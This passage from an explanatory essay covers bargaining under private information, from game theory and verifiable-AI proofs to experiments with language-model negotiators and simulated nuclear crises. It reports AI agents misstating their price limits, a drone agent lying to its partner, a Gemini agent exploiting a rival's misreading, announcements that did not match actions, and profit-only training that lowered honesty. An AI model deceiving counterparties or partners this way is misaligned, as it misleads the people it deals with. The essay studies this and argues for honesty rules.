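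The theorem does not determine which terms the agents will agree on. In the dispute with equally likely types, and leaving the weak point aside, it allows any peaceful deal that gives a strong B at least 0.7, a weak B at least 0.2 and A at least 0.35 on average. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest giving B a share equal to its chance of winning, which is 0.8 if B is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. But A would then expect 0.45, no more than it gets by gambling, so it might well hold out for more. If A and B commit to different deals, they may still fight.

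The assumptions are also demanding, because agents must be able to prove their types and their commitments must hold whatever they learn. In the example, A must be unable to attack the weak point even after learning where it is. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have these abilities, and present the theorem as an ideal that research can work towards.

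The theorem also assumes a common prior. Without one, two sides might inspect the same army and still disagree about how well it would fight, so proof alone would not guarantee a settlement.

### Programs that read each other's code

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1956 about making one's own choice depend on the other side's, and *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to him. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting.

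In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and betrays otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then betray. But the arrangement is fragile, because two programs written for the same purpose would betray each other if they differed by a single character.

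Caspar Oesterheld's version responds to what the other program does instead of how it is written. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Without the ε chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this method to private information. Their program usually begins by simulating the other players' programs to see whether they would disclose their types. If they would, it simulates them again to see whether they would follow the agreed plan, and follows the plan only if they would. It runs similar tests before disclosing its own type. All copies of the program share a source of random numbers, so they cooperate without simulating further at the same points in the chain of simulations, and none wrongly classifies another as a defector.

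A cheat can exploit those moments to gain at most ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where ū is the highest payoff in the game. If ū is 1 and ε is 1 percent, this is about 0.02. A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the simulations longer, because they are sure to end only when two random numbers in a row fall below ε. With ε at 1 percent, that takes about 10,000 levels of simulation on average, and the number of simulations multiplies from one level to the next. The construction proves that such programs can exist, but it is far from practical. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that neural networks could learn to do something similar, though they leave open how.

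An agent that shows its code may also reveal information that it wants to disclose only under certain conditions. To prevent this, it could keep private facts in a separate part of the program. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other completely but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each agent's device would do and report only that. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

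### Would more capable agents solve the problem?

Clifton sees some reason for optimism about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that can match people at most intellectual work. An AI system could let the other side inspect copies of it until satisfied about its commitments, which a government cannot do. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. An efficient equilibrium is always available to agents that can disclose and commit conditionally, so Clifton concludes that agents that do not disclose conditionally must be unable to.

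He gives three reasons why they might be unable to. First, making a system transparent to its rivals may take time and effort, and a developer in a race that stops to do it could fall dangerously behind. Second, early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or design a more transparent successor. Third, there may be limits to what any computer can do. If a complex system's willingness to fight depends on a great many details, the only way to discover it may be to run computationally demanding simulations of how the system would act in many situations. It may also be hard to check that the system being simulated is the real one.

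*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that general progress in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default, because these failures come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. This is compatible with Clifton's view. A cleverer A would calculate its best gamble more accurately and still take it. Only better abilities to prove facts and make binding commitments would change its incentives.

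Clifton warns that small improvements in disclosure or commitment might increase conflict at first, for instance by encouraging agents to make more threats. The weak-or-strong dispute shows how imperfect disclosure could do this. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is strong. It demands only 0.3, and there is no fight. Now suppose A sees the result of a test that identifies B's type correctly 80 percent of the time. If the test indicates that B is weak, A lowers its estimate to 50 percent and demands 0.8. The test mistakes a strong B for a weak one one time in five, and that B fights. The chance of a fight therefore rises from zero to 16 percent, whereas a perfect test would keep it at zero. On average, A gains 0.048 from having the imperfect test and B loses 0.08.

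### What programs can prove in 2026

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof seems well suited to this problem, because it lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner of a secret AI model can publish a short code that commits them to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without showing those weights. The owner can then prove that a given answer came from the model with those weights.

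Such proofs work for language models, but they are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights and are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

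*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs about how a model was trained. In a test on 512 tokens, or pieces of text, producing a proof takes about 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, while checking takes less than half a second at every size. *zkComposer* (2026) notes that producing a proof still takes far more computation than running the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes even the more practical systems as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary ways of serving language models.

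Secure hardware is faster, but its users have to trust the chip. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to see inside. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that outsiders can check which program or model is running there. The paper also lists attacks that have extracted secrets from such hardware by monitoring its timing or memory use.

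This hardware already allows something close to conditional disclosure. An inventor selling an idea has a problem like B's, because once she describes it, the buyer can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents for both sides negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, where the buyer's agent can examine the invention. As *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the scheme, a deal releases the invention and the payment together. If there is no deal, the hardware deletes everything and the buyer learns nothing. The inventor is protected because the secret never leaves the hardware without payment. B's case is harder because A's commitment not to attack has to hold outside the hardware.

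These methods can show that a certain model gave a certain answer, or that a certain program is running, but they fall far short of proving what an agent's utility function is. To choose its demand, A would need to know how B compares war with each possible settlement. In a neural network, no single line of code contains that information. B could prove that its model chose peace in a thousand test cases, but the model might still choose differently in a real crisis.

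*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) comes closer by showing how to prove that a secret system satisfies a public specification in every case, without revealing the system. But someone must first write the specification in exact terms and find a proof that the system meets it. One can precisely specify a rule such as "never sends this command without approval", but it is much harder to see how to do this for "would accept any share above 0.3 rather than fight" when the system is a large language model. A proof about a program also cannot show how many missiles its owner has, or stop the owner from replacing the program later.

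Daley considers how the United States and China might monitor each other's largest AI training runs. A zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but the rival state can combine even a narrow report with satellite images, power use and hiring records to infer a laboratory's schedule. It can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A state therefore has to consider what its rival might eventually infer from each disclosure, and it may become less willing to allow monitoring as AI improves.

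## What experiments with language-model agents show

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market called Project Deal, in which its Claude models bargained on behalf of about seventy people. *Who Should Know What?* reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and the people then met to exchange the goods. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, add that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Researchers can't tell from a market like this how many worthwhile trades the agents missed, because only the participants know the highest price they would have paid or the lowest they would have accepted. In a laboratory, researchers set these limits, so they can measure the value lost through missed trades.

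### How often agents agree

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had language models haggle over ten cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller both name a price and send a message. Once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If that never happens, both get nothing. The game is a repeated version of the double auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied.

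The researchers had each of five models bargain with a copy of itself under four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 games per condition and reached a deal in 97.5 to 100 percent of them.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a price of $2.10 suited every possible pair. The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, under which some worthwhile trades must fail, does not cover cases where the two ranges don't overlap.

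Agents failed to reach a deal more often in the bargaining games of *Who Should Know What?*, where each agent's price limit could be anywhere from 20 to 100. In one condition, the agents knew that some price would benefit them both but did not know each other's exact limits. With four messages allowed, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a deal 70 percent of the time in this condition, compared with 93 percent when they saw both limits. With six messages, xAI's Grok 4.7 reached a deal 80 percent of the time when the limits were hidden and 100 percent when they were visible. These results are the clearest signs that hidden limits stop language models from making worthwhile deals, but each figure comes from only 30 negotiations, and the difference was smaller for other models.

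An agent that always agrees would do well in both experiments, since a worthwhile deal was always available. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included 600 negotiations per model in which the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal would have meant a loss for someone. The opponent was a simulation that never accepted a loss. Twelve of the thirteen models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and the other did so once.

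When a deal was possible, all but one of the models made it more than 90 percent of the time, but they differed in how much they gained from it. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69 percent of the available gain and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52 percent, although Doubao closed slightly more deals. A simple rule that gives up 30 percent of its remaining room with every offer captured 39 percent. The older GPT-4o-mini did worse than the rule, capturing 19 percent.

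### Agreement after a costly delay

Liang and Xu studied a buyer that privately knows whether demand for a product is high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The seller makes the product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. They take turns for up to ten rounds proposing an order quantity and a total payment. The prompts give both agents every other number, including how much each side's payoff shrinks with each round of delay.

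The whole programme covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, where each model faced a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time. Before accounting for delay, they captured 95.4 percent of the possible gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and they lost 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain to this delay, depending on how patient the two sides were.

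In equilibrium, the agents agree quickly because the opening offer, or the reply to it, reveals whether the buyer's demand is high or low. A buyer that opens reveals its demand by the quantity it orders, and the seller accepts at once. A seller that opens makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and a low-demand buyer replies with a counteroffer that ends the bargaining. The models followed this pattern when the buyer opened but not when the seller did. Buyers that opened ordered 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers that opened proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two, which suits neither type of buyer and so does not separate them.

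A round of bargaining between two programs takes seconds, so the loss from delay depends on numbers in the prompt. When Liang and Xu removed those numbers, the agents bargained for even longer.

In 19.2 percent of negotiations, models in the weakest of three tiers signed contracts that lost money for one side, although the prompt told them to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6 percent in the middle tier and zero in the top one. Almost all of these contracts involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that do not reason before answering. Models, particularly older ones, can therefore reach agreement often and still bargain badly.

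### Agents that know more and earn less

In standard models of bargaining, an agent that knows both sides' limits should do better than one that knows only its own. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the better-informed agent did worse with all five language models they tested. The table gives shares of the available gain, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller does | Seller's share when only the buyer does |
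|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

Suppose a bag of rice is worth $2.60 to the buyer and $1.80 to the seller. If the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit and gets 70 percent of the 80-cent gain, it pays $2.04. If it knows the limit and gets 52 percent, it pays about $2.18, which is 14 cents more.

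Ignorance helped because it made opening offers more extreme. A buyer that knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 may open near $1.20, even if the seller's real limit is $1.80. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's real limit in about two thirds of games, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both limits were known. They later conceded more than usual but still finished ahead. Their informed opponents made milder opening offers and conceded more than when both sides were informed.

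Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this result to Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. An agent that doesn't know its demand is unreasonable has no reason to soften it. But the result also depends on the informed agent giving way, since it could have waited, knowing that the buyer would pay up to $2.60.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a result closer to the theory in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. A supplier with a cost of 40 bargained with a purchaser willing to pay up to 120, and the supplier spoke first in each of ten rounds. The supplier's share of the gain was highest, at 56 percent (a price of about 85), when it knew the purchaser's ceiling. With a cost of 70 and a ceiling of 150, its share was again highest, at 68 percent, when it knew the ceiling.

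Less complete information had no consistent effect. A vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry lowered the supplier's share in the first pair and raised it in the second. When the supplier knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, the second pair's agreement rate fell almost to zero. Huang and colleagues call this a market failure, but they ran each set-up only three times, so the collapse may have been chance. Their published records also do not make clear which runs belong to which condition.

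*Who Should Know What?* compares both starting orders for the same pairs of limits and finds that an informed agent could get less than an uninformed one even when it moved second. The order of moves therefore might not fully explain why Huang's informed suppliers did well and the informed hagglers did not.

### False pictures and who believes them

Agents often misrepresented their positions in these games without being told to. In the haggling experiment, GPT-5.2 scored each informed agent's honesty from the transcripts, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, with 1 for statements that were technically true but misleading. When one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in every model. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". A Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a lowest price about a dollar above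 its real one.

These scores are better for comparing agents than for counting lies. GPT-5.2, the judge, was also one of the models tested. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but more often called a statement a lie where GPT-5.2 called it misleading. One of the researchers did the only human check, which covered 20 games.

The uninformed agents believed more than they should have, averaging between 2.3 and 2.7 on a similar scale from complete distrust to complete trust. Yet the misleading messages did not get the informed side a better price. When the researchers blocked all messages between GPT-5.2 agents, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half and the uninformed seller's hardly changed, so the messages had, if anything, helped the uninformed buyer.

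Liang and Xu looked for high-demand buyers posing as low-demand ones so that the seller asks for less. By their classification of the agents' reasoning, high-demand buyers did this in 13.8 percent of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones in 1.3 percent.

A buyer that poses as having low demand has to back this up by ordering about 40 units instead of 80. With the prices above, this cuts the joint gain from about $2,160 to $1,200. The seller, who thinks demand is low, believes the gain is about $960 and asks for its share of that. If a buyer normally gets 13 percent of the gain the seller sees, it makes $281 by being honest and $364 by posing. If it normally gets 40 percent, it makes $864 by being honest and $624 by posing.

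Posing makes sense for a buyer that expects a small share of the gain, and in theory an impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets only about 13 percent. Liang and Xu found that the agents posed least when the buyer was impatient, which they count as a failure to follow the theory. But the sellers did not exploit their advantage either, and impatient buyers facing patient sellers received 40 percent of the gain. Honesty was therefore the better choice for these buyers, though they may not have worked that out.

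Agents also misreport to partners. Huang and colleagues had two drones explore a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone saw the values and reported them to the other, which could not check them. Both were instructed to put the team's score first and their own second. The informed drone gave false values in 72 of 128 reports. In one round it reported a square worth 1 as worth 2, and a square worth 2 as worth 0. The other drone took the square worth 1, leaving the better one for the informed drone. The lie did not lower the team's score in that round, so it was consistent with both instructions.

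Even honest hints about an opponent's attitude can leave an agent worse off. In some of Zhang and colleagues' games, the simulated opponent's wording reflected how accommodating or aggressive it was. All thirteen models captured less of the gain against these opponents than against ones whose wording revealed little, with differences of 1 to 6 percentage points. They conceded too much to friendly language. The effect was smaller when the researchers based the games on real products and prices from Amazon, which gave the agents a firmer basis for judging offers.

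### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The reward was the agent's share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal, and nothing in it encouraged dishonesty.

When only the buyer knew both limits, training the buyer lowered the price by about 45 percent of the available gain. Training the seller when only the seller knew both limits raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the available gain, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 points for trained sellers. The same pattern appeared with more expensive goods that the model had not trained on.

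With the harsher of the two methods, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by agreeing. A rational buyer would have refused. The seller had therefore learnt partly to exploit a weak opponent, and it might gain less against a stronger one.

When a single model trained to play both roles bargained with itself, prices favoured the seller and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. When only one side knew both limits, the total gain fell by up to 14 percent of what was available. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues' program had lost deals in a similar way after practising against a partner that gave in easily.

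When the researchers blocked messages, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so the advantage must have come from its messages. The trained seller still got higher prices without messages, but in one condition it closed only 2.5 percent of deals instead of 63 percent. In an example from the model trained in both roles, the messages were much the same pleasantries as before, but the prices went past the other side's limit. A lower honesty score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has learnt new lies.

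The experiment shows that rewarding a bargainer only for profit can make it less honest, but not how general this effect is, since the researchers trained a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

### When nothing is hidden

If private information causes the loss, disclosing everything should remove it. *Who Should Know What?*, from November 2026, tests this with ten models in three kinds of market. It compares agents that know only their own values, agents that also know how the others' values rank, and agents that know every exact value.

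In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without talking. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6 percent of the possible gain with rankings only and 64.1 percent with exact values. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4 to 62.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 97 to 78 percent.

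The agents' prices still paired buyers and sellers well. With Claude and Grok, those pairs could have earned over 99 percent of the gain, but too many of them failed to trade. Once sellers knew what buyers would pay, sellers in every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers in nine of the ten models bid further below their values. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer willing to pay 100 know each other's figures. If the seller asks for 85 and the buyer bids 55, they don't trade and miss a gain of 60.

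Here, fully informed agents failed to coordinate. Hiding the exact values seems to have made the agents cautious enough to trade. All six pairings of different models that the researchers tried also did worse with full disclosure, by 5 to 15 percentage points, so bargaining with a copy of oneself does not explain the result.

Full disclosure had mixed effects when two agents swapped goods of different kinds. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72 to 86 percent of the maximum and GPT-6 Luna's from 69 to 79 percent, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98 to 91 percent. Knowing exact values helps an agent find a better swap, but it also helps it take more from the other side. In one example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew each other's rankings swapped two units of each good, which was the best possible result. When they knew exact values, one copy gained by getting two units in exchange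 for one, but the pair lost a quarter of the possible total.

A model like GPT-6 Sol already finds nearly the best swap from rankings, so exact values can improve its results only slightly. With ten goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and exact values improved results for nine of the ten models.

The agents could talk during these swaps, and some made misleading claims even when nothing was hidden. A GPT-5.1 agent described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised that agent's own share from 27 to 93 percent. Its partner, which could check the claim because of full disclosure, objected, and the two agreed on a fairer deal.

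### Announcements in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public announcement and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ranged from surrender, through conventional fighting and nuclear threats, to all-out nuclear war.

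An announcement in this game is close to cheap talk, but it can still affect a model's reputation because rivals later see whether the model did what it said. Actions matched announcements about 70 percent of the time overall, with rates between 72 and 75 percent for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Gemini.

Rivals rated each model on whether its recent actions had matched its announcements and on whether it followed through on its stated aims. The table shows how often they gave the best and worst ratings.

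| Model | Announcements highly credible | Announcements not credible | Aims highly credible | Aims not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 8% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 9% | 51% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 21% | 26% | 20% |

The ratings track the averages well but miss how Claude's reliability varied with the strength of its actions. When it chose mild actions, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. When it chose stronger ones, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. A careful rival would have trusted Claude's announcements only when little was at stake. Rivals could see this record but did not adjust to it. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap between Claude's words and actions to poor self-control and did not consider that it might be deliberate.

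In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then showed it, so rivals believed it and pushed further. It lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by escalating suddenly near the end.

In two of those games, a misjudged reputation led to escalation. In one, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won.

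In the other game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for eighteen turns, sometimes after announcing something stronger. On the nineteenth, it chose a wide nuclear campaign. Gemini had identified these "say-do gaps" and predicted a conventional attack. An accident built into the game then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Like the German leaders who dismissed Russia's warnings in 1914, Gemini and Claude allowed for the possibility that their opponent was bluffing but gave too little weight to the chance that it was not.

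Accidents gave the models another kind of private information. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. A Gemini agent misled its rival by not explaining one of these accidents. It wrote that the rival now probably thought it more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would make use of this.

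Threats rarely worked. The rival chose a milder action on its next move after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The study ran few games, and each result has several possible explanations. The deadlines came with stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the story as much as to the deadline. The prompts also encouraged some of the behaviour by describing one leader as unpredictable and, in one scenario, telling the attacker that its opportunity might not come again.

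### Comparing the results with the theory

The theory predicted the results well where the rules were simplest. If one agent makes a single offer and both agents know both limits, the agent making the offer should take nearly the whole gain. In *Who Should Know What?*, GPT-5.1 sellers under these conditions took 97.3 percent of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they received it. When the exact limits were hidden, the figures were 68.8 and 27.4 percent. As in Fearon's model, not knowing the other side's limit made it harder to claim the whole gain.

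When bargaining had more rounds, agents divided the gain more evenly than Liang and Xu's theory predicts. In the theory, a patient buyer gets about 91 percent of the gain against an impatient seller, but the models' buyers got 71 percent. Some of this difference comes from the models themselves. The theory doesn't distinguish between agents from different companies, but under the same prompts, buyers averaged 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's.

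The agents also seem poor at weighing a larger demand against the chance of refusal, which is the calculation behind the risk-return trade-off. Zhang and colleagues gave some agents the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden type. This closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best strategy the researchers could calculate, and 18 percent of the gap for Grok 4.20. It made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. Revealing the opponent's actual type closed the gap completely for both Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, so hidden information was the main obstacle for these two models, as the theory predicts.

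GPT-4o-mini gained little even when given the type. Its results are better evidence of the model's weaknesses than of how bargaining works under private information, and the same is probably true of the small model that paid more than its limit.

The wording of the prompt can also affect whether an agent uses what it knows. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The others kept trust scores and identified the culprit within a few games, but this alone did not significantly increase agreement. When the prompt also told them how to use the scores, the rate of agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. Without testing that prompt, researchers might have concluded that reputation does not matter to these agents.

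The success of uninformed hagglers is harder to attribute to a single cause. It contradicts a prediction from games in which agents take turns, whereas these agents named their prices at the same time. When offers are simultaneous, many prices can be an equilibrium, including ones that favour the uninformed side. But informed agents also made less aggressive opening offers than they did when both sides were informed, which the rules did not require. The most likely explanation is that the agents tend to settle once a deal is clearly available, and the set-up rewarded the other side for exploiting this.

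Payne's simulated crises are the weakest test of the theory because every game had a winner and a loser, decided either by knockout or by the final balance between the two sides. Fearon's puzzle arises when both sides would be better off settling than fighting. In Payne's game, a model that made concessions moved closer to losing and got no share of any savings from avoiding a fight. Its refusal to concede therefore does not show that hidden information prevented a settlement that both sides would have preferred.

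## Designing agents that negotiate under private information

Anyone who sets up a negotiating agent has to decide what it should know, what it should aim for and what it may say. These choices can reduce the losses from private information, but most also give the other side something to exploit.

### What the agent knows and what it may reveal

*Who Should Know What?* describes a buyer's agent whose user hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learnt it would ask for close to $1,000. If the user mentioned only the $500, the agent couldn't leak the $1,000 limit, but it would turn down a price of $700 that the user would gladly have paid.

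The simplest rule is to forbid an agent from stating its limit, as Zhang and colleagues did when they told their buyers never to reveal it in a message. An agent can still give its limit away through its offers, for instance by rising quickly from $500 to $800.

A stricter version lets agents exchange only formal offers. When Liang and Xu tried this, the main patterns in their results stayed the same, so banning other messages may do little harm when agents negotiate a quantity and a payment. Talk matters more when agents trade several goods and don't know what the other side wants. In a small test in *Who Should Know What?*, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they also knew each other's.

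An agent can protect its user's share through coarse disclosure, which means revealing that a deal is possible, or which goods it prefers, without giving figures. GPT-5.1 agents reached more deals when they saw both sides' exact limits, but those deals were much less even. With four messages allowed, the average deal was about as balanced as a 94–6 split when the agents knew the limits, compared with a 70–30 split when they knew only that a deal was possible.

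Grok 4.7 sellers that had access to both limits and moved first took 98.7 percent of the gain, even with six messages. If the item had cost such a seller $400, the user with the $1,000 ceiling would have paid about $992. Other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, divided the gain far more evenly when they had time for counteroffers. A user rarely chooses the other side's model, so it is safer to assume that the seller will exploit an exact figure. But someone who knows both limits has to tell the agents that a deal is possible, since neither can work that out alone.

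A confidential mediator could use the exact values without passing them on. In a test of this approach, a third copy of the same model proposed a swap that both agents could privately accept or refuse. With exact values, the mediator came close to the highest possible total gain, while agents negotiating directly did better with rankings alone. With less information, direct negotiation beat mediation because the agents could learn from each other as they talked.

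This mediator had the true values, however. A real one would have to ask for them, and the user with the $1,000 ceiling might well report $500. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that rules that make honest reports worthwhile may have to let some good deals fail. A mediator is therefore most useful when it can check what the agents tell it.

### How much weight to give the other side

In Fearon's model, A risks a fight partly because it ignores what the fight would cost B. A designer could instead have A maximise its own payoff plus w times B's payoff. As before, d is the amount A demands beyond its chance of winning, cA is A's cost of fighting, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.

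If A raises its demand by 0.01 and B accepts, A now counts the gain as only 0.01 × (1 − w), because it also cares about B's loss. The extra risk is that a B that was almost indifferent now fights. That hardly changes B's payoff, so A still loses d + cA. The gain and the loss balance when (1 − w)(C − d) = d + cA, which gives

d = (C(1 − w) − cA)/(2 − w),

or zero if that is negative. The table uses the earlier numbers: even odds, a cost of 0.1 for A and a cost of up to 0.4 for B.

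| Weight on B's payoff (w) | A's demand | Chance of a fight | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Average loss from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 | 0.378 | 0.066 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 28.6% | 0.553 | 0.402 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 16.7% | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.022 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

A little concern for B is cheap. At a weight of 0.25, A gives up 0.003 and B gains 0.024.

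Training can also push the weight on B's payoff below zero. Clifton warns that selecting agents that do best relative to their opponents may reward spite. An agent that cares only about its lead over B has a weight of −1, which raises the chance of a fight to 58 percent.

A considerate agent is easier to exploit when the other side makes the demands. Suppose A puts a weight of 0.5 on B's payoff, and B offers it a share x. A values the settlement at x + 0.5(1 − x) and a fight at 0.4 + 0.5(0.5 − cB), so it accepts any x of at least 0.3 − cB. If cB is really 0.1, A accepts 0.2, whereas a selfish A would accept no less than 0.4. If B convinces A that cB is 0.3, A will give up the whole prize. B therefore gains by exaggerating how much a fight would hurt it, whereas it would want a selfish A to underestimate this.

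A designer can limit the damage by applying the weight only to A's own demands and having A refuse any offer worth less to it than a fight. B can then get at most 0.6 by pretending. The results in the table still hold because A makes the only demand there.

The agent's restraint still lowers its user's payoff. If every agent used a weight of 0.5 in this way and was in each position half the time, the average payoff would rise from 0.467 to 0.489. But a user whose agent was selfish while all the others used the weight would get 0.498. A marketplace could require every agent to use the weight, but a single user has little reason to adopt it alone.

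### Rules about honesty

An agent known never to lie can say that its limit is $500 and be believed, but its silence then gives away information too.

Suppose an item costs a seller $400. Nine buyers in ten will pay at most $500, and the rest will pay up to $1,000. If the seller can't tell them apart, she asks for $500 and makes $100 each time. Asking for $1,000 would earn her only $60 on average.

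Now suppose the buyers' agents never lie, and the seller offers a price of $490 to any agent that states its limit is $500. Agents with that limit say so and save their users $10. The seller asks the other agents for $1,000, because they have the higher limit and cannot claim the lower one. She makes $141 on average, and users with high limits no longer save $500.

Clifton describes this same unravelling for agents that can prove their strength, but here a reputation for honesty takes the place of proof. A designer can prevent it by having every agent refuse to discuss its limit, even when answering would save its user $10. One company can impose this rule on all its agents, but the rule protects users less if other companies' agents answer.

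A ban on false statements leaves an agent free to open with a low offer. A stricter rule would require its offers to match its real limit, but the agent would then gain less if the other side didn't follow the same rule. In the double auction with values from $0 to $100, two traders who both shade their prices gain about $7.03 each per meeting, compared with $8.33 each if both were honest.

If only the buyer is honest and the seller knows it, the seller's best asking price is two thirds of her own value plus $33.33. She then gains $11.11 on average and the buyer gains $3.70. Their total gain is slightly larger than when both shade their prices, but the honest agent's user gains about half as much as in that case.

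Some bluffs about a reservation price are closer to lies than others. In the haggling experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, one seller called a price "fair" when it was well above the lowest it would accept, which is misleading but vague enough to pass as an opinion. Another seller stated a false lowest price and meant it to be believed.

It seems better to count false claims about limits as lies. The usual defence of such claims is that experienced negotiators expect and ignore them, but the agents in that experiment did not ignore them enough, and many people who deal with an agent will not be experienced negotiators. Exempting these claims would also defeat much of the purpose of the rule, because an agent whose limit really was $500 could no longer convince anyone of it. Without an exemption, an agent can still protect its user by opening low and declining to name its limit.

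### Making failure less costly

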